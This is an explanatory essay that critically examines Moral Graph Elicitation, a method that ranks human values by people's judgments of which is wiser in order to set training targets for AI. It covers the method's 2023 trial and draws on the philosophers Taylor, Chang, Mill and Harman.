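# Can people's judgments that a value is wiser guide AI value aggregation?

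## What does ranking values by wisdom mean, and what does it assume?

Ranking values by wisdom is a way to decide which human values an AI system should follow when people's values differ. Researchers describe to participants someone who used to act on one value and now acts on another, and ask whether that person became wiser, rather than asking participants which value they prefer. The values that people judge wiser rank highest, and a developer can then train a model to act on them. The main scheme of this kind is Moral Graph Elicitation, which Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) proposed in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* and tried out with 500 Americans.

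A value, in the narrow sense used here, is a set of things a person attends to when choosing because attending to them is part of living well, not merely a means to something else. Klingefjord and colleagues give the example of picking a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend. The diner checks that the place is open only because a closed restaurant is no use. The diner also considers whether the room allows an intimate conversation, and cares about that closeness for its own sake, so attention to it counts as a value.

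### Why a developer needs a target

A language model can give many different answers to the same question. To train it to favour some kinds of answer over others, developers need an account of which answers are better. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes its account as the Model Spec. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes *Claude's Constitution*, which it says plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes how Claude behaves. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) report in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers around the world now publish such documents, but they find little independent guidance on how to write one.

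OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that a model cannot work out how to be "helpful and safe" through intelligence alone, as it could in subjects like mathematics, which have objective criteria of success. Being helpful and safe involves tradeoffs between things people care about, and often there is no answer everyone would accept. A written target also gives people something to train towards, test against and revise. The need for one has grown as models act more independently. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI says it wants models to understand human values well enough to use good judgment when their instructions do not cover a situation.

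Value aggregation means combining what many people care about into one target for training an AI system, so somebody has to decide whose values to include. This happens whether or not anyone plans it. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) examine the stages of building a model, from collecting data to choosing the training objective, and find people with conflicting interests at every stage. Developers usually combine those interests implicitly or not at all, and a small number of people make the choices.

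Some developers have started to ask outsiders how their models should answer. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI had about 1,000 people in 19 countries rank four possible answers to each of a series of prompts. It compared their rankings with those of a model that applied its Model Spec. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI changed parts of the Spec as a result. It also acknowledged that no single default could satisfy all the participants, and that they had judged answers in isolation, with too little context and time to deliberate.

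*Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes how Anthropic instead talked with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, hoping that the conversations might inform Claude's constitution. These people reflect for a living, but Anthropic picked them itself, whereas the other company consulted a broad crowd that had little chance to reflect. Ranking values by wisdom is attractive because it might let a developer consult the general public and still end up with the insight of those who understand a question best, without naming the experts in advance.

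### One question, several answers

Klingefjord and colleagues showed some of their participants a message in which a parent writes that their 10-year-old son refuses to do his homework, spends all his time at the computer, and needs to be made to behave. They asked these participants what a chatbot should consider when replying. Three of the values that came up were instilling discipline, igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment.

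Suppose a hundred people judge these three values, half of them strict and half easy-going. The numbers below are invented to show how the methods give different results.

| Value | First choice of | Strict half accepts | Easy-going half accepts | Bridging score | Pairwise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discipline | 45 people | 90% | 30% | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Family environment | 30 people | 70% | 70% | 0.49 | 0.65 |
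| Curiosity | 25 people | 30% | 80% | 0.24 | 0.35 |

If the developer counts votes, discipline wins with 45. The chatbot would suggest fixed homework hours and a limit on computer time, even though 55 of the hundred would have put something else first.

Bridging gives another result. A bridging statement wins support from both of two opposed groups. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes a simple way to score this, used by the online discussion platform Pol.is, which multiplies the share of one group that agrees by the share of the other. Discipline gets 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The family environment wins with 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the chatbot would suggest that parent and son sit down and settle the matter without a fight.

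Bridging has known weaknesses. Klingefjord and colleagues complain that the winning statements are often vague, and cite an instruction for the model to choose the response with the most good qualities. The result also depends on finding the right opposed groups. Community Notes, a system on the social network X, shows readers' corrections to posts when people who usually disagree with each other find them helpful. It represents disagreement along a single line, roughly left to right. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) identifies a second, largely independent line that the scoring rule does not account for, which seems to be trust in institutions. Parents might divide over religion as well as strictness, and a value that both strict and easy-going parents accept could still offend one side of the religious divide.

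The most common method in practice is the preference comparison. Paid annotators see two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these picks to predict which answers people will like, and the developer trains the chatbot to score well with it. When annotators really disagree, this process amounts to an election rather than a measurement of a single shared taste. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with unlimited comparisons and a flexible enough reward model, the learned ranking exactly matches that of the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn rival. In the invented case, 55 people prefer the answer based on the family environment to the one based on discipline, and 75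 prefer it to the one based on curiosity, so its average score is 0.65, the highest of the three. The Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers, and critics have long objected that such answers can be bland.

The same hundred people could instead read about someone who relied on discipline, wore themselves out, and then found they got further with curiosity, and judge whether this person became wiser. If 62 say yes, curiosity ranks above discipline, although it came last in the vote, the bridging score and the pairwise score. The chatbot would then ask what holds the boy's interest at the computer and how his schoolwork might connect with it.

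This last result has a basis in the real trial, where participants judged curiosity wiser than discipline when motivation was the issue. They found no such relation between curiosity and a healthy family environment, so neither ranked above the other.

Klingefjord and colleagues have two reasons for wanting the fourth method. The first is that values depend on context, and an average loses the knowledge of which value suits which situation. The second is that people learn, so a method that looks for the most popular or most widely shared value would pick what they call "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". For example, someone who has raised three children may have outgrown the value that a new parent would vote for, and such a method will miss what the experienced parent learned.

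They therefore define one value as wiser than another in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second there. The new value might clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it against other things that matter. For example, a parent who wanted discipline because it would give the boy a sense of achievement may find that curiosity gives him one more reliably. Klingefjord and colleagues call this reconciling values and reserve the word "aggregative" for voting, averaging and bridging. But their scheme also turns many people's judgments into one target, so it is value aggregation in the broad sense.

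### What has to be true

In the invented case, 62 people said yes to a question about a fictional person. Concluding from this that a chatbot should prefer curiosity to discipline requires four further assumptions.

1. **People can tell a gain in wisdom from a mere change.** Values change for all sorts of reasons, including tiredness, new friends and advertising. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want to separate changes that a person would endorse on reflection from drift under outside pressure or manipulation. There are also innocent changes that teach nothing. A parent who stops thinking about curiosity and starts thinking about family harmony may simply have come to care about something else.

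2. **They do so consistently.** If the same person reads the same story next month and gives the opposite verdict, the first verdict says little about wisdom.

3. **They do not simply reward agreement.** In the invented case, 55 people already accept curiosity as a guide. If those 55 make up most of the 62 who call the move to curiosity wise, the developer has mostly repeated an approval vote under a grander name. A yes from someone who still favours discipline would be much better evidence.

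4. **Aggregation keeps the signal.** Each participant judges single moves between two values, and a computer program turns the answers into a ranking. Sound judgments could still produce a bad ranking if the program gave a few mistaken ones too much weight. Training can then make matters worse. Halpern and colleagues point out, for ordinary preference training, that a small gap between the scores of two answers can greatly change how often a model gives each of them when the developer optimises hard.

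Two terms from the study of measurement help to distinguish these. Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Validity is the degree to which it captures what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable, but its readings are wrong. A 70-kilo man will see 75 every time, so averaging a hundred readings won't correct the error. If the scale instead jumps at random between 65 and 75, it is unreliable, but averaging does help.

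Judgments of wisdom are reliable if they are consistent, and valid if they distinguish wisdom from mere change and from agreement with the judge's own views. Unreliable judgments might be tolerable, since a developer can collect more of them and let the random errors cancel, but invalid judgments are harder to repair.

A scale that adds five kilos to everyone would still rank the members of a family correctly from lightest to heaviest. The errors that matter most for a ranking are those that differ from one person to the next, as they would if the scale added five kilos only to tall people. The equivalent for wisdom judgments would be a widespread liking for values that sound gentle and modern. Most participants would then call the move from discipline to curiosity wise, whatever its merits, and asking them again next month or asking a thousand more people would give the same result. This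 is a shared bias, an error that pushes most judges the same way, and from the outside it looks just like agreement about wisdom. A scale can be checked with a ten-kilo weight, but nobody has a certified gain in wisdom for checking these judgments.

### One's own change and someone else's

"She became wiser" and "I became wiser" are different kinds of judgment, and they can go wrong in different ways.

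Suppose a mother spent a year enforcing homework hours, gave up, and began to build on her son's interests. If she says that she has become wiser, that is a first-person report. She knows what she tried and how her son reacted, which no outsider does. But she has to remember what she used to think, and she has a stake in believing that she has improved. If a stranger reads her story and agrees that she became wiser, that is a third-person verdict. The stranger has no stake in her progress and no memories of her past to distort, but knows only what is in the story and may fill the gaps with opinions about how to raise children.

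Klingefjord and colleagues define "wiser" by comparing a person's own values. A new value is wiser than an old one if someone who has learned to choose by the new value no longer needs the old one. The judgments they collected, however, were about other people. Participants read stories about fictional people, written by the language model GPT-4, and said whether those people had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues hold that people can assess such a change without having lived through it. They may well be right, but this does not follow from the definition and needs separate evidence.

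Evidence about one kind of judgment therefore may not apply to the other. Evidence that people misremember their former opinions would weaken the mother's report, but it would matter much less for verdicts on invented characters, who have no memories to get wrong. Evidence that a well-told story can sway its readers would cast doubt on the stranger's verdict but not on the mother's report. Both problems would arise if researchers replaced the generated stories with real ones from users' conversations, as Klingefjord and colleagues suggest for future work. Participants would then be judging a change that they know only through the memory of the person who went through it.

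## How does Moral Graph Elicitation work, and what did its trial find?

Klingefjord and colleagues designed Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE) for ordinary people to complete online in about 15 minutes. Participants talk to a chatbot about what an AI system should consider in a difficult conversation, and end up with a short written description of one value. They then read three stories about people who changed their values. A program combines everyone's answers into a network, the moral graph, and picks out the values a model should act on.

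### From an opinion to a values card

MGE starts from a scenario, a message that a chatbot has no obvious right way to answer. In the 2023 trial, participants chose one of three scenarios. One was the message from the parent whose son refuses to do his homework. Another was from a user who said she was a Christian girl considering an abortion and asked what she should do. In the third, the user asked which weapons the January 6 rioters used.

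GPT-4 conducted the interviews and also wrote the stories. It first asked what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. People tend to answer with a rule, a goal or a slogan, so GPT-4 had to find the value behind the answer. It could ask what the participant pays attention to when making this kind of choice, or what good thing the rule protects. If those questions didn't work, it could ask about a time when the participant had lived by the value, or about someone they admired for doing so.

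One participant began the abortion interview by writing that the girl should do what Jesus would want and that an abortion would be murder. When the chatbot asked about her own life, she recalled a time in college when she thought she was pregnant. She wrote that she would have had an abortion, and she remembered how scared she had been. Her faith had since matured, and she now looked to the Bible for guidance. The chatbot turned this into a card called "Religious Adherence". She accepted it for Christian users only, because she could not encourage anyone to follow what she considered a false religion. The chatbot replied that the card would not guide its conversations with everyone, which seems inconsistent with the scheme's aim of producing a shared target.

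A values card has a title, a one-sentence summary and a list of things to pay attention to, which Klingefjord and colleagues call attentional policies. The list includes only policies that matter to the person for their own sake.

The list makes a card more precise than a word like "honesty", which covers several values. One person who values honesty may qualify their claims to fit the evidence, another may watch for ways a listener could misread them, and a third may look for a bodily sense that they are speaking truthfully. They would get three different cards. In the trial, 97% of participants arrived at a card.

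Several hundred interviews produce many nearly identical cards, so the program merges duplicates. It compares the lists on the cards, but not the titles, using embeddings, which represent texts as numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A language model then checks whether two similar cards express the same value. They count as the same only if people following either list would attend to exactly the same things and the participants who wrote the cards would both regard any remaining difference as an oversight. If the program finds a match, the participant sees the existing card instead of a new one and says how well it fits. When Klingefjord and colleagues checked with participants afterwards, 95% felt that the merged card represented them well. All later votes concern merged cards, so a bad merger would affect the ranking by pooling support for two different values.

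### From two cards to a story

When several values apply, a model can't determine from the cards alone which one to follow. The scheme therefore uses its definition of wisdom, under which value *a* is wiser than value *b* in a context if a person who has learned to choose by *a* no longer needs the old value *b* there. A language model extracts these contexts from the scenario as short phrases, such as "when motivation is an issue".

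The definition concerns a particular person. After learning to rely on curiosity, one parent might no longer need discipline while another still does, and neither would be mistaken. Testing this directly would therefore mean finding many people who had learned to live by *a* and asking whether they still needed *b*. That would be slow, and for many pairs of cards there might be nobody suitable to ask, so MGE uses invented people instead.

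A language model first groups cards that could plausibly be wiser or less wise versions of each other. For each pair, it answers a series of questions and uses the answers to write a transition story. Klingefjord and colleagues show every step for the move from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity".

The discipline card lists what ChatGPT should attend to, including inspiring examples of discipline, role models, strategies for instilling discipline, and the sense of achievement that discipline brings. The curiosity card lists moments when the user's eyes light up, signs of genuine curiosity, and opportunities to guide the user towards their passions. GPT-4 had to identify what both values were really about, and generated the answer "achievement and personal growth". It then had to explain what had become clearer about the old value, discipline, and generated the explanation that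 curiosity can drive growth and achievement more powerfully than discipline alone.

Next, GPT-4 adapted the items on the old card for the new one. It added curious people who achieve great things in their field to the inspiring examples, and replaced strategies for instilling discipline with guiding people towards their passions. It kept the sense of achievement, but described it as more fulfilling when it came from following one's curiosity.

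In the finished story, the narrator used to believe that discipline was the key to success and stuck to routines, but often felt exhausted and uninspired. Then a chat with a friend about astronomy led to hours of eager reading that the narrator didn't have to force. The narrator concludes that curiosity can bring growth and achievement "in a more enjoyable and sustainable way".

This story is about an adult with a hobby, not a parent asking a chatbot for advice about a child's homework. Participants who agreed that the narrator became wiser were judging someone who already wanted to achieve something and had found a more pleasant way to do it. The same may not hold for a ten-year-old who would rather be at his computer, and only the phrase "when motivation is an issue" connects the two cases.

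The steps are meant to exclude what Klingefjord and colleagues call shifts in focus, in which a person comes to care about something fundamentally different. A real gain in wisdom should serve the old concern better, so the model has to name a good that both values share. But the instructions also tell the model to make the change look like a plausible gain, so the story may influence readers' judgments. They acknowledge that this needs more study.

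### From votes to arrows

Each participant judged three stories, each shown with its two cards. The program chose stories whose values resembled the participant's own. The arrows in the graph are therefore based on judgments about fictional people, not on reports of participants' own growth.

*Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* (August 2023), by the Meaning Alignment Institute, the research group behind MGE, originally proposed showing participants another person's card and asking whether it was more comprehensive than the one they had just written. Participants would then have judged a move away from a value they held themselves. In the trial, they could instead vote on a move between two values that both came from other people.

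Accounts differ on which answers participants could give. Klingefjord and colleagues list three: yes, no and not sure. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* (October 2023), the first report on the trial, lists four: an increase in wisdom, a decrease, a move to an unrelated or parallel concern, and not sure. The difference affects what a vote means. Someone who thinks the narrator has merely taken up a new interest can say so with four options, but with three would probably have to answer no, like someone who thinks the narrator has become more foolish.

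The accounts also differ on when the program draws an arrow, or edge, between two cards. Klingefjord and colleagues require a majority to agree that one value is wiser than the other in the context. In the earlier report, the Meaning Alignment Institute describes a stricter rule. The program drops an edge if a substantial minority thinks it should point the other way, or if the answers have high entropy, meaning they are widely scattered. Entropy is the sum of *p* × log₂(1/*p*) over all the answers, where *p* is the share of people who gave each answer. It is 0 if everyone agrees and 2 if people divide evenly among four answers.

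The following votes are invented, with twenty people judging each story.

| Story | Wiser | Less wise | Parallel concern | Unsure | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.57 |
| B | 11 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1.60 |
| C | 11 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |

All three stories produce an edge under majority rule. Under the stricter rule, C fails because nine people think the narrator became less wise. Hardly anyone thinks that about B's narrator, but B could fail on entropy because many voters saw no gain or couldn't tell. How strict the rule is in practice depends on its cut-offs, and the Institute refers readers to its code for those.

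The edge counts don't match either. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute, 71 possible edges had enough votes to be considered, and the program removed only 2 because people disagreed about the direction. That leaves at most 69, whereas Klingefjord and colleagues report a graph with 100 edges. The two counts may come from different stages or follow different rules, but neither source explains the gap. The figure of 2 in 71 also leaves out any edges that failed on entropy, so it doesn't show that voters nearly always saw a gain in wisdom.

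Formally, Klingefjord and colleagues define the moral graph as a collection of five sets, *G* = (*S*, *C*, *U*, *V*, *E*). *S* contains the scenarios, *C* the contexts, *U* the participants, *V* the merged values cards and *E* the edges. MGE is then a function that takes scenarios and participants and returns contexts, values and edges:

MGE: (*S*, *U*) → (*C*, *V*, *E*)

In this formal definition, an edge represents a single participant's judgment, but elsewhere in the paper an edge requires a majority. The second sense is more useful here because it distinguishes an individual's vote from the edge that many votes produce.

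### From arrows to winners

The program finds the winning values in each context using PageRank, an algorithm first developed to rank web pages. A card in the moral graph scores well if arrows lead to it from other cards, and an arrow from a high-scoring card counts for more.

If some participants judge *A* wiser than *B*, and others judge *D* wiser than *A*, PageRank counts the support for *A* over *B* towards *D* as well, even if the first group never saw *D*. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling an unusual job by asking everyone in the world to name the best person they know and then following the chain of referrals, rather than asking everyone to vote for a candidate.

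The Meaning Alignment Institute had argued for this in its August 2023 design with an example. Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's. By deferring to Betty, Alice arguably endorses Betty's judgment in this area, so her vote can also count for Carla. The Institute saw that following such chains might take a model far from anything most people had voted for. It therefore proposed a setting for how far up a chain the program should go, so that developers could give up some wisdom for more legitimacy.

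The argument is reasonable as long as Betty holds the value that Alice admires and is comparing Carla's value with it. In the trial, "Betty" could be anyone who read a story about a move from *A* to *D*. She need not have lived by *A*, and the people who ranked *A* above *B* expressed no confidence in her. Without such confidence, the program has to assume transitivity, meaning that if *A* is wiser than *B*, and *D* is wiser than *A*, then *D* is wiser than *B*. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the assumption, think it holds for at least one step, and call for more research.

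Transitivity fails in a cycle, where people judge *A* wiser than *B*, *B* wiser than *C*, and *C* wiser than *A*. Klingefjord and colleagues expect cycles when a question is really about who wins and who loses, so that no value could satisfy both sides. MGE cannot settle such questions, so the researchers suggest that a developer could hold a vote or give people separate models.

### What the trial measured

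OpenAI funded the trial with a grant. Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and matched them to the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes. The final graph had 85 values and 100 edges. It contained one small cycle, and the program ignored that cycle's edges when it chose the winning values.

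With three stories each, 500 people could cast at most 1,500 votes. Even if every vote had concerned one of the 100 edges that made it into the graph, the average edge would have only 15 votes, and eight people would be enough for a majority.

Most of the headline results concern how participants felt about the process. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value was placed fairly in the graph. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75% had gained respect for the other participants. In the summary of its 2023 report, the Meaning Alignment Institute writes that this last group gained respect for people "across the political divide", but the survey question it describes was about other participants in general.

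These results matter for legitimacy, because a developer who wants the public to accept a shared set of values needs a process that people will complete and trust. The trial suggests that MGE is such a process. But people can feel well represented by their card and still be wrong about which of two cards is wiser. The Meaning Alignment Institute also cautions that participants had never used a model trained on the graph, and that their satisfaction would probably fall once the graph had consequences that some of them disliked.

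Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two control studies, each with 300 participants, again representative of the United States, on Pol.is, the platform that looks for statements with support across opposed groups. In one, they repeated a consultation from Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project, in which members of the public propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. In the other, they asked participants how ChatGPT should respond to the girl considering an abortion. MGE scored higher than the Pol.is process on every survey question they compared.

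It is hard to tell which part of MGE produced its results. Its participants had a personal conversation with an attentive interviewer and received a polished statement of something they cared about. In the abortion study on Pol.is, the opening statements were 25 first replies from the MGE interviews, the raw remarks that the interviewer was supposed to get beyond. MGE participants may simply have enjoyed being listened to. The trial had no third group that did the same interview, received the same kind of card and then voted for their favourite values. Such a group would have shown whether the question about wisdom adds anything.

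A few results bear more directly on accuracy. In one extra step, participants saw six cards, some from their own scenario and some from the other two, and picked the ones they thought would be wise to apply in their own. They chose cards from their own scenario 38.2% of the time and cards from the others 38.3%. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values generalise to new situations, but the cards may instead be so broad that they sound wise anywhere, which would explain the result equally well. Klingefjord and colleagues make much the same complaint about Pol.is. The program had also picked the six cards partly for their resemblance to the participant's own card, so many unsuitable ones would never have appeared.

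The graph's coherence is weaker evidence than it seems, because although confused judgments ought to produce contradictions, random arrows would not have produced many cycles either. If each edge joins a different pair of cards, a network of 85 cards and 100 edges must contain at least 16 independent loops, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A loop becomes a cycle only if all its arrows point the same way round, which happens by chance one time in four for a loop of three arrows and one time in sixteen for a loop of five. Sixteen random loops would therefore yield about four cycles if they all had three arrows, and about one if they all had five. The single cycle in the trial is a little better than chance, or no better, depending on the shape of the network. The language model also chose which stories to write. If it mostly wrote them in the direction it found plausible, the low number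 of cycles partly reflects the model's own ordering of the values.

The Meaning Alignment Institute searched its data for cases in which a Republican backed one value, a Democrat backed another, and both judged a third value wiser than their own, and it reports finding many in the graph. These judgments are stronger evidence than most because people who rank someone else's value above their own are not just voting for themselves. However, the search needed only one Republican and one Democrat for each case, and it did not measure how often people from the two parties agreed.

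Klingefjord and colleagues also report that a value common among women who had considered an abortion rose in the PageRank ranking as more participants voted.

### What became of the moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues did not train a model in the trial, but they described how a developer could. For each message in a conversation, a program would identify the context and look up the winning value for that context. Human raters or a language model would then score possible replies by how well they followed that value's card, and the developer would train the chatbot on those scores. As a demonstration, they prompted GPT-4 to pick cards from the graph during a conversation in which one of the three researchers played the parent of a child who did not want to take his Ritalin.

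In its 2023 report, the Meaning Alignment Institute planned to collect values from around the world for 100 scenarios instead of 3, and estimated that recruiting participants and running the models would cost $50,000. It then wanted to fine-tune a version of ChatGPT on the result and test whether people preferred it.

The next step instead relied on synthetic data, meaning text written by a language model. In the grant proposal *Wise AI*, Klingefjord promised an open model, a dataset and an academic paper within four to six months. The resulting model, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B* (2024), is a small language model based on Meta's Llama 3.1 that marks which value inspired each part of its answer. According to its documentation, there is no accompanying paper. The training data came from a chain of prompts that had a language model reason about a user's situation and decide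 what deserved attention. The model uses the format of the values card, but because nobody voted on whether one value was wiser than another, it can't show whether the judgments of the 500 Americans would make a chatbot wiser.

The 2023 trial seems to be the only one with human participants so far, and no independent group appears to have repeated it. The Meaning Alignment Institute has not announced a second trial in the posts on its website, the latest of which is from February 2026. An undated project list from the Institute mentions a large synthetic moral graph in progress and a proposal to use moral graphs in the dispute over housing policy in San Francisco, for which it was still seeking money.

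Even so, Edelman and colleagues continue to cite the trial as evidence in *Full-Stack Alignment* (December 2025), which argues that AI systems and institutions both need "thick models of value", structured descriptions of what people care about and why. MGE is their main worked example. They write that 89% of participants found both the process and the outcome fair, even if their own value did not win. That claim combines answers to two separate questions, whether people felt represented and whether their value had a fair position.

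Edelman and colleagues are more cautious about the approach as a whole. They describe thick models of value as "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples, and list whether MGE can scale to larger and more diverse populations as an open question. They also suggest that AI systems representing the public in fast-moving regulatory decisions could consult a moral graph to work out what people would accept, without polling them each time.

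The Meaning Alignment Institute has recently turned to the character of AI models. In *Model Integrity and Character* (February 2026), Klingefjord praises Anthropic's constitution for Claude because it describes in detail what a value like honesty involves, much as a values card does. He objects that the constitution has no formal account of how values relate to one another or how to revise them. The edges of a moral graph were meant to provide such an account.

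## Why might a change of values count as evidence that the new value is better?

A change of values by itself shows very little, so Klingefjord and colleagues need a reason for MGE to treat some changes as discoveries. They draw on Charles Taylor for the idea that a wiser value clarifies the old one, and on Ruth Chang for the idea that it balances the old one with other concerns. This approach appeals to them because people can justify a single step from one value to another without first agreeing on an ultimate moral rule.

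### Changes that remove a mistake

In *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1989), Taylor argues that moral reasoning doesn't need "criteria", meaning considerations that both sides must accept and that are enough to decide between them. Even without criteria, it may be possible to show that the move from position X to position Y is a gain, and that nobody could plausibly describe the move back as one. Taylor is responding to the common view that, without criteria, reason can't settle moral disputes such as the one over abortion, where each side relies on something it finds self-evident and neither can persuade the other.

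He takes his model, the history of physics, from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. Aristotle's followers held that nothing moves without a mover, so they struggled to explain why a cannonball keeps going after it leaves the cannon. In Galileo's physics, continued motion needs no explanation. Anyone who adopts Galileo's view can account for the cannonball and see why the Aristotelians got stuck, whereas the Aristotelians had no comparable account of Galileo's success. The comparison favours Galileo's physics, although neither side had to accept the other's standards at the outset.

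Taylor's boldest argument is the closest to what people judge in MGE. In one example, Joe isn't sure whether he loves Anne, because he also resents her and vaguely assumes that nobody can do both. Once he realises that the two are compatible, he no longer doubts that he loves her. In another, Pete, an eldest son, screams at his parents and bullies his younger siblings because he half-consciously believes that the family owes him more. Once he recognises this belief, he can't defend it, and he drops it. Joe and Pete trust their new views because they know they reached them by clearing up a mistake, whereas we usually call a change an improvement because we have already decided that the new view is better.

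However, Joe may have just talked himself into staying with Anne, rather than cleared up a confusion. Taylor compares changes like Joe's to taking a second look. Someone who seems to see a pink elephant in a classroom looks again carefully and trusts the second look more, even if it still shows an elephant. This comparison gives Joe limited support, because people learn to trust careful looking by finding out when a careless look misled them, and they find out less often and less clearly when their moral views are wrong. A better defence of Joe is that his story contains a claim other people can examine, about whether love and resentment are compatible, and his feeling of relief has no bearing on whether that claim is true.

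So Taylor's argument is strong when the narrator of a story identifies a specific mistake, and much weaker when the narrator only reports feeling clearer. The narrator of the story about discipline and curiosity does seem to have made a mistake, which was to believe that achieving anything meant forcing oneself. But another narrator might have waited for curiosity to strike, taken up and dropped six hobbies, then finally set aside an hour every evening for the piano and found that interest grew with skill. That narrator would also have dropped a false belief, that interest has to come first. If both stories are plausible, the one-sidedness that Taylor's argument depends on is missing. Discipline and curiosity may correct each other's faults, or suit different people. A participant who reads only the story in favour of curiosity would have no reason to notice this.

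Taylor also claims less for such arguments than a moral graph requires. They show people who hold X that Y is better, but they don't show people who hold a third view that they should adopt Y. For example, the case for curiosity over discipline may persuade a strict parent, but it gives no reason to a parent who cares most about peace at home. If curiosity ranked highest in some context, a chatbot trained on the graph would still apply that value to both parents.

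Taylor also does not claim that every dispute can be settled this way. He thinks some differences between distant cultures may be impossible to settle by argument, and that the only way to find out is to try in each case.

### Values that settle a conflict

In *All Things Considered* (2004), Chang asks how anyone can weigh things as different as cost, health and taste. She imagines a department choosing between two philosophers, one more original and the other with a better sense of history. Most people would say that great originality outweighs a slightly better sense of history. Chang argues that the two qualities can't determine their own weights, because how much each matters depends on what the choice is about. A more comprehensive value, philosophical talent, includes both and determines how much each counts. Chang thinks the same is true when the conflicting values seem to have nothing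 in common, though the value that unites them often has no name.

If a value doesn't need a name, one might suspect that a philosopher can combine any considerations and call the result a value. Chang calls such inventions "Frankenstein" values and offers a way to detect them. Suppose someone has to choose the best of a corkscrew, an equation and a plate of sushi, judging the corkscrew by its usefulness, the equation by its beauty and the sushi by its taste. They could decide that beauty counts ten times as much as taste, but nothing would make that weighting right or wrong. With a genuine comprehensive value, a person can get the weights wrong. Someone who thinks neat handwriting is nine-tenths of philosophical talent, for example, misunderstands what philosophical talent is.

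A useful check on a values card is whether it explains what was mistaken about acting on the earlier value. Edelman and colleagues suggest that respect for the person one is talking to might settle conflicts between honesty and tact by explaining when each should come first. If it does, a doctor who hides a diagnosis to spare a patient's feelings has misunderstood what respect requires. But a language model could also write a card called "Respect" that combines looking for chances to be honest with looking for chances to be tactful. Such a card would sound wiser than either value alone, but it wouldn't help the doctor decide whether to disclose the diagnosis.

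Chang's own example gives mixed evidence on whether ordinary people can tell the difference. Two secretaries in 1950 are talking about their bosses. They agree that demanding sex in exchange for keeping a job is worse than treating predatory behaviour as a joke, so they can compare cases. Yet they would deny that any single value lies behind their comparisons, because nobody had yet named sexual harassment. People may therefore judge particular cases correctly and still reject a card that describes the value they are using. Chang is hopeful that people will recognise such values once they attend to them, and a well-written card might help.

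Chang's theory gives a standard for calling a new value better, but it does not make a change of values evidence that the new value meets that standard. It is a theory of what makes a choice rational, and in *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being* Chang allows that a person might reach the right choice by following an authority, without thinking about the comprehensive value. She also admits that she cannot say what holds the parts of such a value together, and offers the picture on a jigsaw puzzle as a metaphor. Critics can fairly object that a standard nobody can spell out will be hard to apply to 85 cards.

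### Asking those who have tried both

John Stuart Mill proposed a more practical test in chapter 2 of *Utilitarianism* (1861). To judge whether one pleasure is better in quality than another, as reading poetry might be better than eating sweets, he relies on people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them clearly prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, it is the better pleasure. If they disagree, the majority decides. A fool's preference for his own pleasures doesn't count, because he has experienced only those.

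Mill was writing about pleasures, but his idea extends easily to values. It also explains why a change of values might be evidence that the new value is better, because someone who has lived by both has information that other people lack. MGE does not require its voters to have lived by both values.

Taylor thinks Mill's argument fails even when the judges are qualified, because people can prefer something, or be unable to stop wanting it, without its being worth wanting. A smoker who has tried life with and without cigarettes may strongly prefer to smoke. Taylor distinguishes ordinary goals, which we have no reason to pursue once we stop wanting them, from goals we think we would be worse people for abandoning. Mill's judges report preferences, which could reflect either kind. The interviewer in MGE tries to address this by asking people what they care about for its own sake. That question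 would probably exclude cigarettes, but it doesn't establish whether the things people name are worth caring about.

Mill himself noticed another problem, that many people who know the higher pleasures give them up for lower ones. He replied that they have usually lost the capacity for the higher kind, which fades easily when their work and company don't exercise it. This is often true, but the reply is dangerous because it lets the person running the test disqualify every judge who gives an unwelcome answer. Mill would need evidence of the loss that doesn't depend on what the judge prefers.

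### When the change makes the judge

In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009), Elizabeth Harman examines a common way of deciding what to do. She was once deciding whether to work on a paper or see a film, realised that she would be glad the next day if she had worked, and concluded that she should work. This seems sensible, but the same reasoning can mislead a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. If she has the child, she will love it and be glad she had it, yet she ought to wait.

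Harman argues that the girl's later gladness need not be a delusion. The young mother may see clearly that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and still reasonably not wish her child away, because she now loves a particular person whom she could not have loved before the birth. So a later preference can be reasonable and well informed without showing that the earlier choice was right. The inference works only when being glad is a sign that the choice was best, as with the paper.

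If the girl waits, she will love the child she has later and be glad she waited. Harman argues that having a baby at fourteen would still be unreasonable, so the problem is not only that she will be glad either way.

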